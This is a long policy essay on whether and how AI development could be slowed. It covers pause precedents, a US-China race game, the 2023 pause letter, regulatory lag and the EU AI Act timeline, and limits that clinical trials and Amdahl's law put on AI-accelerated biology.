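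The pause on recombinant DNA is the best precedent for people who want to slow AI. The technology was extremely valuable, its own researchers asked for the delay, and they resumed once they had rules. It was also an easier case than AI, because the researchers were few, the dangers turned out smaller than they had feared, and no company had yet spent billions on the work.

Barnett and colleagues think nuclear weapons are the true test, because nothing else can do what they do. Many countries wanted them, and President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. But only nine have them today. Many states that could have built them went without because of treaties, inspections and American promises of protection. People could not abolish nuclear weapons, but they did slow their spread.

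Restraint can also be a mistake. According to Grace, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. People have often delayed valuable technologies, for good reasons and bad, but none of the precedents shows a permanent halt to something that offers large and immediate profits or military power. It is therefore more useful to ask how well people can restrain AI than whether they can. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) takes this approach, listing "capability restraint" as one of three abilities that safe development depends on.

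### The race as a game

Competition is a more serious obstacle to slowing AI progress than the state of science. Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993, in a passage quoted in *A path to human autonomy*, that laws against advances in automation merely ensure "that someone else will get them first". His argument holds only if getting them first is an advantage.

Grace illustrates the point with a game in which two rivals each decide whether to build advanced AI. A side that builds loses one unit. If either side builds, there is some chance of a disaster in which each side loses ten units. If only one side builds and there is no disaster, it takes ten units from the other. Each cell in the table gives the American result first and the Chinese result second. Grace works out the case of a 50% risk, and the 10% case follows from the same rules.

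| | China waits | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **10% risk:** America waits | 0, 0 | −10, 7 |
| **10% risk:** America builds | 7, −10 | −2, −2 |
| **50% risk:** America waits | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **50% risk:** America builds | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

At a 10% risk, America and China face a prisoner's dilemma. America does better by building whether or not China builds, since it gets 7 rather than 0 if China waits, and −2 rather than −10 if China builds. China reasons the same way, so both build and get −2, although both would have preferred to wait and get 0.

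At a 50% risk, America should still build if China builds, because −6 is better than −10, but it should wait if China waits, because 0 is better than −1. This is an assurance game, in which each side wants to do what the other does and both would wait if they could trust each other. With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game at a 45% risk, and above 90% neither side would build even if the other did.

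Grace says the numbers are made up. The least believable one makes extinction no worse than losing to the other country. If extinction is ten times as bad as losing, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma at a risk of about 8% instead of 45%. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) cites a large survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similarly bad was 5–10%, depending on the question's wording. A typical researcher's estimate is therefore close to the boundary between the two games, so fairly small disagreements about risk can decide whether racing makes sense.

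The two governments also need to agree about the danger. If one thinks the risk is 2%, it will build regardless. The other will expect this and build too, even if it thinks the risk is 20%. Smith argues that a slowdown requires China to be properly frightened. This follows directly from the game, and it applies to America too.

Verification matters in both games, for different reasons. In the assurance game at 50% risk, America should wait only if it is at least 80% sure that China is waiting. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust is not enough, because each side would gain by cheating on a rival it trusted. Inspectors can deter cheating if they catch it early enough for the other side to start building too. The cheat then gets −2 instead of 7, so at a 10% risk cheating stops being worthwhile once inspectors catch it more than 78% of the time.

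An agreement to slow AI could be hard to verify. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons in 1972, then ran an enormous germ-weapons programme, which it could hide because the treaty provided for no inspections. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that slowing AI could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. Missile silos could be counted from satellite images, but those images can't show what a data centre is computing. But large data centres are much easier to find than germ laboratories, and few companies can make the most advanced chips.

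The game also assumes that a second racer adds no danger, which is doubtful if racing makes both sides careless. If extinction is ten times as bad as losing, and one builder alone creates a 20% risk of it, America should stay out when joining would raise that risk by more than seven percentage points, even though China is building. Grace found a similar result in a more detailed model, in which one side's safety research also partly protects the other. Even with only a 7% chance that an unsafe AI would kill everyone, and a rival that spent nothing on safety, the best strategy was to put everything into safety and lose the race. This result depends on the rival getting half the benefit of that research, which a suspicious rival might refuse. But it shows that a rival's racing isn't always a good reason to race. Grace (2023) also points out, in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*,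 that the AI itself might win this race, unlike a conventional arms race, which one country can win.

### How far ahead America is

The size of America's lead limits how long it could pause on its own. At the start of 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the leading American models by about seven months on average since 2023. In late 2026, the best Chinese models were still some months behind.

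A lead of several months allows a short pause but not a long one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and therefore probably an agreement with China. Catching up is easier than leading, because a follower can copy methods that already work. Chinese companies that caught up would therefore not necessarily pull ahead right away, and an American pause could slow them a little by giving them less to copy.

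People who agree about the danger disagree about how to use this lead. In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) says he would prefer a global pause. If that fails, he wants the companies that take safety seriously to stay ahead for as long as possible and then "burn the lead". They would stop just short of superintelligence and use their most advanced models for safety research until their rivals had nearly caught up. He objects to companies stopping on their own now because they would use up the lead before it was most valuable.

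Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a company could stop conditionally, moving its researchers to safety and product work, inviting others to join, and resuming training if they did not. This is sensible in an assurance game, since the company might learn, after losing a few weeks of its lead, that its rival also prefers to wait. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would lose those weeks and gain nothing. Irving admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were responding, and companies rarely act on such evidence. Lifland favours a similar plan for America, which would pause and negotiate. If China insisted on racing, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

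### The 2023 letter

In March 2023, three months after Grace's essay, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on all AI companies to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

A reader of the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge immediately raised the objection about rivals, asking what would have happened if Germany had built the atomic bomb and America had not. The newsletter's author answered that China had no prospect of gaining an edge in six months. The bomb is a strange example, because Germany had largely given up on building one by 1942, while the Americans spent years racing to beat it.

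No leading company paused, and in July 2023 Musk announced a new AI company. But the letter helped make the subject respectable, and governments held their first international summit on AI safety that November. No one released a model clearly better than GPT-4 during the six months the letter had proposed for a pause, so the public might hardly have noticed one, though it would have delayed models then in training.

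The failure of the letter shows that competing companies won't stop just because they are asked, as the prisoner's dilemma predicts, but it doesn't show that a government couldn't make them stop. In June 2026 the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, as Parekh (2026) recounts in *'All Together Now' in AI*. This affected the sale of models and not the research behind them, but it happened quickly and the companies complied. When the heads of several leading AI companies asked for a slower pace that September, the American and Chinese governments declined. At least in the United States, the obstacle at that point was the government's unwillingness to act more than a lack of power.

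### Whether a pause would backfire

The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 30 November 2026, that humanity now has its best chance to build superintelligence. wolajacy thinks AI progress has only two basic causes. Chips get cheaper, which helps slowly, and investors put in more money, which helps quickly but depends on their mood. wolajacy argues that a pause would frighten investors away and that the boom would be hard to restart, leaving only the slow improvement in chips. wolajacy also thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction now.

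Investors' moods do change. Cahn (2026), an investor, writes in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* that AI shares were falling steeply that same month while the technology kept improving. This supports wolajacy's view that the boom is fragile, but it also shows that capabilities don't collapse as soon as share prices do. A few weeks is too short to tell whether capabilities would hold up for years.

The slow improvement in chips matters more than wolajacy allows. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, the same training run will cost one thirty-second as much after a ten-year pause. A run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $31 million, which many companies and some universities could afford, and it would be surprising if none of them ever did it. The main difficulty with a pause is that it becomes harder to enforce as training gets cheaper.

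In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) compares the fear that AI development would never restart after a pause to refusing to let someone put out a fire on your clothes in case you can never get warm again. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky also rejects the choice between building such AI now and never building it, since people could take the time to do it properly.

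Other critics worry that a pause would make the next step too large. Suppose that the biggest training runs use four times as much computing power each year, and that factories keep making chips during a two-year pause. When the pause ends, a company could jump straight to a model trained with 16 times the computing power of the largest one before it. This would bring AI roughly back to where it would have been without the pause, but researchers would have missed the chance to study the models in between, and society would have had no practice with them. Governments could reduce the danger by raising the limit in stages or by limiting chip production too. The worry is also hard to reconcile with wolajacy's, because factories would have much less reason to keep making chips if investors fled.

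In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) argues that a pause now would let trailing companies catch up and force everyone into riskier strategies. He sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, so he would save the leaders' advantage for later. His argument about timing is reasonable, but it relies on his belief that a sudden leap in capabilities is unlikely. Mechanize sponsored the post, which Decker says reflects his own views.

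Decker also argues that a pause would in practice be permanent, because no one can ever prove that an AI isn't secretly plotting. But he also observes that nobody can prove that two people understand each other, and that we have to be content with communication being "solved enough". Governments could end a pause on the same basis, as they approve aircraft and medicines without proof that these products will never kill anyone.

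The case for a pause depends partly on how likely it is to become permanent. Suppose that launching superintelligence now has a 20% chance of killing everyone and that a pause would halve this. Someone who thinks never having superintelligence is as bad as extinction should favour the pause if its chance of becoming permanent is below 11%. For someone who thinks a future without superintelligence would be half as good as one with it, the limit is 25%. Grace thinks a pause is unlikely to become permanent, while wolajacy expects that it would. The precedents support Grace's view, because biologists returned to recombinant DNA within a few years, and the technologies neglected for decades were mostly expensive ones with good substitutes.

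## Why laws and governments move more slowly than technology

Any limit on AI, such as a pause or a safety test, depends on governments, which usually need years to write a law and more years to enforce it. Nick Land takes this delay as proof that control is no longer possible, while other accelerationists take it as proof that governments are incompetent. Whether either conclusion holds depends on what governments do during those years.

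### Cultural lag

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn coined the term "cultural lag" for the delay between a change in material conditions and the matching change in laws and customs. His main example was accidents at work. Under judge-made common law, an injured worker had to sue the employer and prove negligence. This worked tolerably well when most people farmed or used hand tools, but then railways and factories began injuring people in large numbers. Ogburn judged that America came to need laws that compensated injured workers automatically at some time between 1850 and 1870, but most industrial states had them only by about 1915. He estimated that accidents at work killed around 300,000 men between 1870 and 1910.

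Writing the laws took very little of that half-century. Americans could have copied the law Germany passed in the 1880s. American courts struck down early versions in Maryland, Montana and New York, but after 1910 the states moved quickly, and 42 of the 48 had a law by 1921. Much of the lag came from disagreement about whether employers should pay, which faster procedures would not have settled.

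Critics thought the concept too subjective, according to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, and the example shows why. Ogburn could count the states that had passed laws, but he had to decide for himself when they *should* have passed them. A factory owner would have chosen a later date. People who say the law is behind on AI are also judging what the law ought to be.

### Too early to know, too late to change

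The British researcher David Collingridge described a different obstacle in 1980. When a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that control is costly partly because many people by then have an interest in keeping the technology as it is.

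CFCs are an example. Refrigerator makers adopted these gases around 1930 because they were neither poisonous nor flammable. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, but by then people all over the world had them in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1987 governments agreed to limit them, and by 1996 rich countries had almost stopped making them. The dilemma delayed control for decades but did not prevent it, because chemists found substitutes and the damage was slow enough to reverse.

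Collingridge's remedies for his dilemma were mostly ways of making mistakes easier to fix. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open and to prefer many small installations to a few huge ones. A hospital that followed his advice would keep its radiologists in practice while it tried out an AI system, so that it could drop the system if it turned out badly. Genus and Stirling point out that people cite the dilemma far more often than these remedies. People often treat it as an argument for strict early rules. Adam Thierer, a free-market policy analyst, reads it this way in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), and objects that scholars who want early control rarely say what it would consist of. This is a fair criticism of some of those scholars, but not of Collingridge.

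### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the tendency of law and regulation to fall behind the technology they govern. Larry Downes stated it as a law in 2009: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Thierer quotes him approvingly and notes that Downes was mostly cheerful about it.

Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, adds that law may be getting slower while technology speeds up. Legislatures are deadlocked, agencies struggle to update their rules, and courts take years. Some technologies therefore come under obsolete rules or none at all. An introductory essay in the book he edited, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), explains why obsolete rules matter. Legislators, regulators and judges all apply principles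 to facts, so they can still reach bad decisions from good principles if they have the facts wrong.

Downes's law implies that the gap between technology and law must keep growing, but a growing gap isn't always dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes this point about AI capability and human control. Safeguards may still be more than sufficient while capability grows faster than control, and a constant gap may have been unsafe from the start.

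New laws go through roughly the same steps in most democracies. Officials gather evidence, write a draft and invite comments. Legislators amend it and vote. An agency then hires staff and writes detailed rules, which the people affected can challenge in court. In the United States, writing these rules has become especially slow. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes how additional analyses and reviews have made agencies reluctant to write formal rules. Instead, they issue guidance or take informal action against companies, which is quicker but gives the public less chance to object.

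Marchant's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* argues for "soft law", such as voluntary standards and codes of conduct. Marchant accepts that soft law is flawed but suggests that the alternatives may be worse. Companies can agree on a code in months, but it binds only those who want to follow it, so it is least useful against a company determined to race.

### A century in a decade

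To show what the pacing problem would become if AI greatly accelerated research, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines the technological and political changes of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and an American plane drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months later. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and thirty new countries write constitutions within a year.

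If people also thought and acted ten times faster, history would simply run at a higher speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse's concern is asymmetric acceleration. Speeding up technology alone is equivalent to slowing down everyone's thinking. They offer a second version of the thought experiment in which the century takes its normal hundred years but people are awake for only a tenth of their usual time. Someone who is normally awake for 16 hours and 40 minutes would have

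$$\frac{1000 \text{ minutes}}{10} = 100 \text{ minutes}$$

or one hour and forty minutes a day, to do their job, read the news and decide how to vote. If technology moved twice as fast, people would have eight hours and twenty minutes. If it moved a hundred times as fast, they would have ten minutes.

Their best historical case is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. If events had moved ten times faster, it would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have had about 14 hours, instead of six days, to choose his response after learning about the Soviet missiles. At first he and most of his advisers leaned towards bombing them, but he eventually chose a naval blockade. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the discussions, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, the course they took would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

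The crisis would have been that short only if Soviet ships had also crossed the Atlantic ten times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise that progress would be uneven. AI might speed up mathematics a great deal and shipping hardly at all. Events inside computers, such as a cyberattack, could speed up far more than a naval confrontation.

The hundred-minute day also makes people seem more helpless than they would be. Governments don't have to decide on every invention, so officials could focus on the few that matter most. They could set up ten committees where they now have one, and AI could summarise the evidence for them. But ten committees can't replace the one president or parliament that makes the final decision, and no committee can observe the ten-year effects of a technology that is one year old. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help significantly, but they think human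 brains and institutional schedules would still limit good decisions.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the most thorough attempt to regulate AI by law, and its history shows which steps of lawmaking take time. Officials began preparing for it in 2018, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act implementation timeline* (2025). The European Commission drafts EU laws, and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, has to agree on them with the European Parliament. The table's dates for the Act come mainly from the Council's *Timeline* and the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

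| Date | The AI Act | AI at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | OpenAI's best model is GPT-3, from 2020 |
| December 2022 | The Council agrees its position | ChatGPT is six days old |
| June 2023 | Parliament agrees its position | GPT-4 is three months old |
| December 2023 | Council and Parliament agree on a text | Google announces Gemini in the same week |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | OpenAI releases its first "reasoning" model a month later |
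| February 2025 | The first bans apply | The Chinese company DeepSeek has just released R1 |
| August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models apply | OpenAI releases GPT-5 five days later |
| August 2026 | Transparency rules apply and more enforcement begins | The American government has recently restricted two companies' best models |
| December 2026 | A ban on AI for making sexual deepfakes applies | METR has found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before |
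| December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply, 16 months late | Some forecasters expect AI to have overtaken the best human researchers |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside other products apply, a year late | |

The EU took 39 months to get its AI law from proposal to entry into force. The rules for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, will apply 40 months after that, so about half of the delay comes after the politicians have finished. Lawmakers had planned on 24 months for that stage. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed the dates, attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national authorities that would check compliance.

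Those rules apply 40 months after the Act entered into force. If the length of software task that AI can complete kept doubling every four months, roughly the recent pace, it would grow about a thousandfold in that time.

The high-risk rules may still age fairly well because they concern what people use AI for. An employer who rejects applicants because of their race does the same wrong whether the model was built in 2021 or 2027. A rule about the models themselves becomes outdated sooner. The Act presumes that a model is especially risky if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations, a number that made sense in 2023. Its drafters expected this problem and let the Commission change the number without a new law.

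Europe also benefited from moving slowly. The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use and had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which can write a poem or screen a job applicant. ChatGPT was released before Parliament had settled its position, so legislators could add rules for these models. If the EU had finished the Act within a year, the law would have largely missed the most important kind of AI.

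The EU can legislate faster when it has to. The Commission proposed the amending regulation on 19 November 2025, as recorded in the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The final regulation appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* calls this "the very last minute". The process took eight months, about a fifth of the time the original Act needed. But changing some dates and definitions is much easier than writing a new law, and the EU used the amendment mainly to give itself more time. The ban on sexual deepfakes is better evidence that legislators can respond to events. They added it during the negotiations because "nudification" apps had spread since 2024, and it took effect about a year after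 the Commission's proposal.

### Would it be better not to try?

Many accelerationists would say the EU should have left AI alone. Thierer calls the alternative "permissionless innovation", where people may try new technologies by default and governments deal with problems if they arise. He thinks a policy built on imagined worst cases will also prevent the best ones. In his Technology Liberation Front essay, he writes that societies have always managed to "muddle through", with people and technology adjusting to each other as they go.

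On the legal side of this argument, Dickinson thinks that general laws against fraud, defamation and negligence already cover most of what people could do wrong with AI. He describes a recurring pattern, seen with the printing press, the elevator and the comic book, in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then pass bad laws about it. New rules also tend to favour big companies, which can afford lobbyists to help shape them.

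The panic over comic books looks silly now, but Ogburn's injured workers show what can go wrong when people rely on general law. Beginning in 1837, English and American judges adapted the common law to the factory by creating new defences for employers. An employer could refuse to pay if a fellow worker had caused the accident, if the victim had been partly careless, or if the danger was an ordinary part of the job. New York officials later investigated 902 accidents and found that 44% of the victims had received nothing. Dickinson accepts that the law should occasionally change, so he could treat workers' compensation as a rare exception, and the disagreement would then be about whether AI is another.

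Permissionless innovation works best when the harm from a mistake is small, visible and possible to compensate, as with a bad restaurant-booking app. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon does not meet those conditions, because a court can order damages only after the attack, and the company might not be able to pay them.

Accelerationists who complain that slow government is mere obstruction are sometimes right, but slow government does not always slow technology. Delay stops a company that needs permission before it can act, as with a nuclear reactor, but a company that needs no permission can carry on until someone forbids it. AI companies have mostly been in the second situation, so slow legislatures have usually been good for them, though they do have reason to complain about slow permits for power lines and data centres. Anyone who wants both quick permits and slow regulation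 is asking for less restraint rather than a faster government.

### Governments in a hurry

Governments can act quickly in an emergency. In March 2020 the US Congress approved about $2 trillion of relief just over two weeks after the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic. The Trump administration also acted quickly when it suspended sales of Anthropic's best models in June 2026.

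Those decisions were fast partly because they were simple. A government can send out money or stop a sale with the staff it already has, but it can't inspect hundreds of AI systems until it has trained inspectors. An emergency also has to be obvious to prompt a fast response, and experts may disagree about the danger from a new model. If a serious new problem arrived every month, officials could not set aside their other work for each one.

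Haste can also produce bad laws that last. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. The government later relied on it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans, and it took until 2015 for a federal appeals court to rule that the Act had never authorised this.

When a government hurries, not everyone benefits equally. The foreword to Marchant and colleagues' book describes the Luddites, English textile workers who began smashing machines in November 1811. Within five months Parliament had made machine-breaking a hanging offence. Children who worked in textile mills waited until 1833 for a limit on their hours that inspectors could enforce.

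### How much AI could speed up government

AI might let governments work faster without becoming careless. The public consultation on the AI Act drew 304 submissions, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Timeline of Developments*. A language model could summarise them all in minutes, compare them with the draft and point out contradictions. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to start building such tools now, and to remove the bureaucratic rules that make it hard for officials to use advanced AI.

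The gain depends on how much of the work AI can do. Suppose that AI makes a share $f$ of the process ten times faster and leaves the rest alone. A process that used to take $T$ months then takes

$$T\left[(1-f)+\frac{f}{10}\right]$$

For the AI Act, $T$ is the 79 months from the proposal to the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems. Nobody has measured $f$, so the shares in this table are only examples.

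| Share of the work that becomes ten times faster | Total time | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79 months | none |
| Half | 43 months | 1.8 times |
| Three-quarters | 26 months | 3.1 times |
| Nine-tenths | 15 months | 5.3 times |

Cutting 79 months to 26 would be a large improvement, but the process still wouldn't keep up with technology moving ten times faster, because the unassisted quarter of the work would take 20 of the 26 months. In the same way, the three-month human review kept Yudkowsky's doublings from accelerating without limit.

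People trying to influence regulators will use AI too. In 2017 American regulators received about 22 million comments on rules for internet providers, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. With modern AI, a lobbyist could make each fake comment different and convincing. Officials would then need AI just to handle comments as well as they did before. They would probably buy it from a company they regulate, which would give that company a new way to influence them.

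### What could be faster

Some of the time that legal procedures take protects people, including those who run AI companies. Under the European Union's amended rules, an AI company has the same procedural rights as the maker of any other product. It normally gets at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts against it, and less in urgent cases. An accelerationist who fears arbitrary government should want to keep this response period.

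Time also lets lawmakers find their mistakes. The original AI Act required every company that used AI to ensure that its staff understood it well enough. Small firms found this burdensome, and the 2026 amendments reduced it to a duty to take supportive measures. The change may partly be a victory for lobbyists, but legislators learned about the burden only because the duty had already applied for a while.

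Most steps contain some waste and some time that people need:

| Step | What governments could speed up | What takes time anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | Testing models before release, reading studies | Waiting for slow harms to appear |
| Consultation | Sorting and comparing the replies | Letting people hear of a plan, understand it and object |
| Voting | Translation, waiting for a place on the calendar | Persuading opponents and finding a compromise |
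| Building an agency | Hiring staff and writing standards before the law passes | Gaining experience with real cases |
| Enforcement and appeal | Backlogs, slow replies between offices | Hearing the other side, correcting wrong decisions |

The delays in Europe's standards and national authorities belong mostly in the middle column. So do the four months the EU's AI Office may take to tell a national authority whether it will act on a request. More staff would probably shorten that wait, and lawmakers have asked the Commission to provide them. Public notice is a harder case. American drug regulators must announce an advisory meeting at least 15 days ahead, which MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest may have delayed a Covid vaccine in 2020. Fifteen days is a long time in a pandemic, but without any notice only insiders would know about the meeting.

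The Cuban crisis involved both kinds of delay. The six days of argument in Washington may have prevented a war. But Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also had to wait up to half a day for each other's messages, which only made the crisis more dangerous. The following year, their governments set up a direct line, which sped up the messages without reducing the time the leaders had to think about them.

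The wait between elections is the hardest delay to shorten. EU citizens elect the European Parliament every five years. If a century's worth of technological change happened in a decade, they would get one chance to object for every fifty years' worth of change. More staff and better software would not fix that. To have a say more often, voters would have to hold more frequent elections, decide some questions by referendum, or slow the technology down.

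## Where biology, experiments and adoption limit speed

Even if legislatures could pass good laws overnight, social change would still take time, because cells would divide at their usual rate and researchers would have to wait years to learn whether a drug keeps people alive. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei asks how much AI could speed up progress and what would still hold it back. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

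### Returns to intelligence

Amodei applies the economic idea of marginal returns to intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and he thinks extra intelligence also helps little once something else runs short. He lists five such limits and thinks AI could gradually find ways around some of them.

| Limit | Example | How AI might get around it |
|---|---|---|
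| Speed of the outside world | Cell cultures take days or weeks, and human studies take years | Invent laboratory methods that replace animal experiments |
| Lack of data | Physicists have more theories than accelerator results to test them | Help build a bigger accelerator |
| Complexity | The paths of three bodies orbiting each other soon become unpredictable | Hardly at all |
| Human constraints | Trial rules, habits, governments | Help improve the trial system |
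| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | It can't |

He thinks that roughly one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and he argues that cleverer researchers could have made many of them sooner. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. He guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years.

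The history of CRISPR only partly supports the claim that AI could speed up biological discovery. Researchers found the unusual repeating DNA sequences in 1987 without knowing what they did, and no experiment showed that they help bacteria fight viruses until 2007. Some of that delay occurred because researchers failed to connect existing findings, which AI could fix, but some occurred because the data didn't exist yet.

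Amodei also says he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. The second is no faster on average, but it is harder because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Suppose each round of experiments takes a year, however clever the researchers are. In ten years, AI could run ten rounds, with thousands of experiments at once in each, and learn from every round before starting the next. In one year, it could run only one round and would have to be right the first time.

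### How long trials take

New medicines have to go through several rounds of this kind. After laboratory and animal tests, a company usually tests a drug on people in three phases. In phase 1, it gives the drug to a few dozen volunteers for some months to find a safe dose. In phase 2, it looks for signs that the drug works in up to a few hundred patients, which can take two years. In phase 3, it compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, usually over one to four years. With the gaps between phases, human testing often takes six or seven years, and a regulator then needs most of a year to review the results. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market.

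Amodei accepts that bureaucracy causes some of the delay, but he blames much of it on drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need a big study to tell whether it is worthwhile. The statistics support him. For a typical trial, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the drug's average benefit divided by the ordinary variation between patients. If $d$ is 0.1, each group needs about 1,600 patients. If the drug works five times as well, it needs only 64. Better drugs would therefore allow much smaller trials, but a smaller trial isn't always shorter. If a drug is meant to prevent heart attacks over five years, someone still has to wait five years.

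### What shrank in 2020

The Covid vaccine trials are the best example of compressed testing. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days. The first volunteer received a dose in March, and American regulators authorised two vaccines in December. The previous record for developing a new vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s.

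The design was quick partly because researchers had already spent decades on mRNA, the molecule these vaccines use, and years on related coronaviruses. Most of the other time savings came from cutting out waiting. A company normally finishes one trial phase, studies the results and raises more money before it starts the next. In 2020, companies overlapped the phases, governments paid for production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and regulators read the data as it arrived. Money and urgency made this possible, so the speed is poor evidence of what greater intelligence could do.

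The biological steps took about as long as ever. Pfizer's volunteers waited three weeks between doses, and American regulators wanted at least half of them to have two months of follow-up after the second. Enough volunteers also had to catch Covid to show whether the vaccine worked. Pfizer's main result came from 170 infections, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. These built up within four months because the virus was widespread. If it had been ten times rarer, the company would have needed ten times as many volunteers or roughly ten times as long.

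Amodei thinks regulators arguably should have approved the COVID-19 vaccines in about two months. The gap between doses and the follow-up period already add up to nearly three months, so meeting his timetable would have meant approving the vaccines with less safety data, or perhaps running trials that deliberately infected volunteers. That might have been the right decision when thousands of people were dying every day, but it would have meant accepting more uncertainty, which AI could not have removed through intelligence alone.

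### A ten-year drug programme

The American computer designer Gene Amdahl described the general problem in 1967, when engineers hoped to make computers faster by adding processors. If a share $p$ of a job becomes $s$ times faster and the rest stays the same, then

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p)+\frac{p}{s}}$$

This is known as Amdahl's law, and it also limits how much AI could speed up the writing of laws. Suppose a drug programme takes ten years, with three for research, six for human trials and one for regulatory review. If AI makes the research 100 times faster, $p$ is 0.3 and $s$ is 100. The speed-up is only 1.42, so the programme still takes about seven years. Infinitely fast research would save only another 11 days.

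| What AI speeds up | Research | Trials | Review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 years | 6 years | 1 year | 10 years |
| Research 100 times | 11 days | 6 years | 1 year | 7 years |
| Research 100 times, trials 2 times | 11 days | 3 years | 1 year | 4 years |
| Research 100 times, trials and review 4 times | 11 days | 18 months | 3 months | 1.8 years |
| Research 100 times, trials and review 10 times | 11 days | 7 months | 5 weeks | 9 months |

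Amodei assumes in his forecast about biology that a drug could go from start to finish in about a year, which in this example would require trials and review to become seven times faster. The forecast therefore depends largely on faster trials, and brilliant AI scientists would not be enough to make it come true.

Amdahl's law limits how quickly each drug can reach patients, but not how many drugs can be developed at once. If AI found ten times as many good candidates and hospitals tested them all at the same time, patients would still wait seven years for the first of them, but would then get ten times as many new medicines every year. Hospitals would need enough volunteers for all those trials. Finding volunteers is hard today, but it would be easier if the drugs worked so well that small trials could show their benefit.

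AI could also help by choosing better drug candidates. Suppose researchers try one drug at a time for a disease, and each attempt takes seven years. If one in ten succeeds, they need ten attempts on average, or 70 years. If AI raises the success rate to one in two, they need two attempts on average, or 14 years, even though each trial takes as long as before. Real researchers test several drugs at once and abandon most failures early, so the actual gain would be smaller. But this is probably the optimists' best argument, because choosing better candidates doesn't require regulators or human bodies to change.

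### Changing the slow steps

Optimists also reply that AI may shorten the trials themselves. Amodei hopes for cell and animal experiments, or even simulations, that predict much more accurately what a drug will do in people. For drugs against ageing, he wants reliable biomarkers, measurements such as blood tests that quickly show whether a treatment is working. Without them, a trial of such a drug could last decades.

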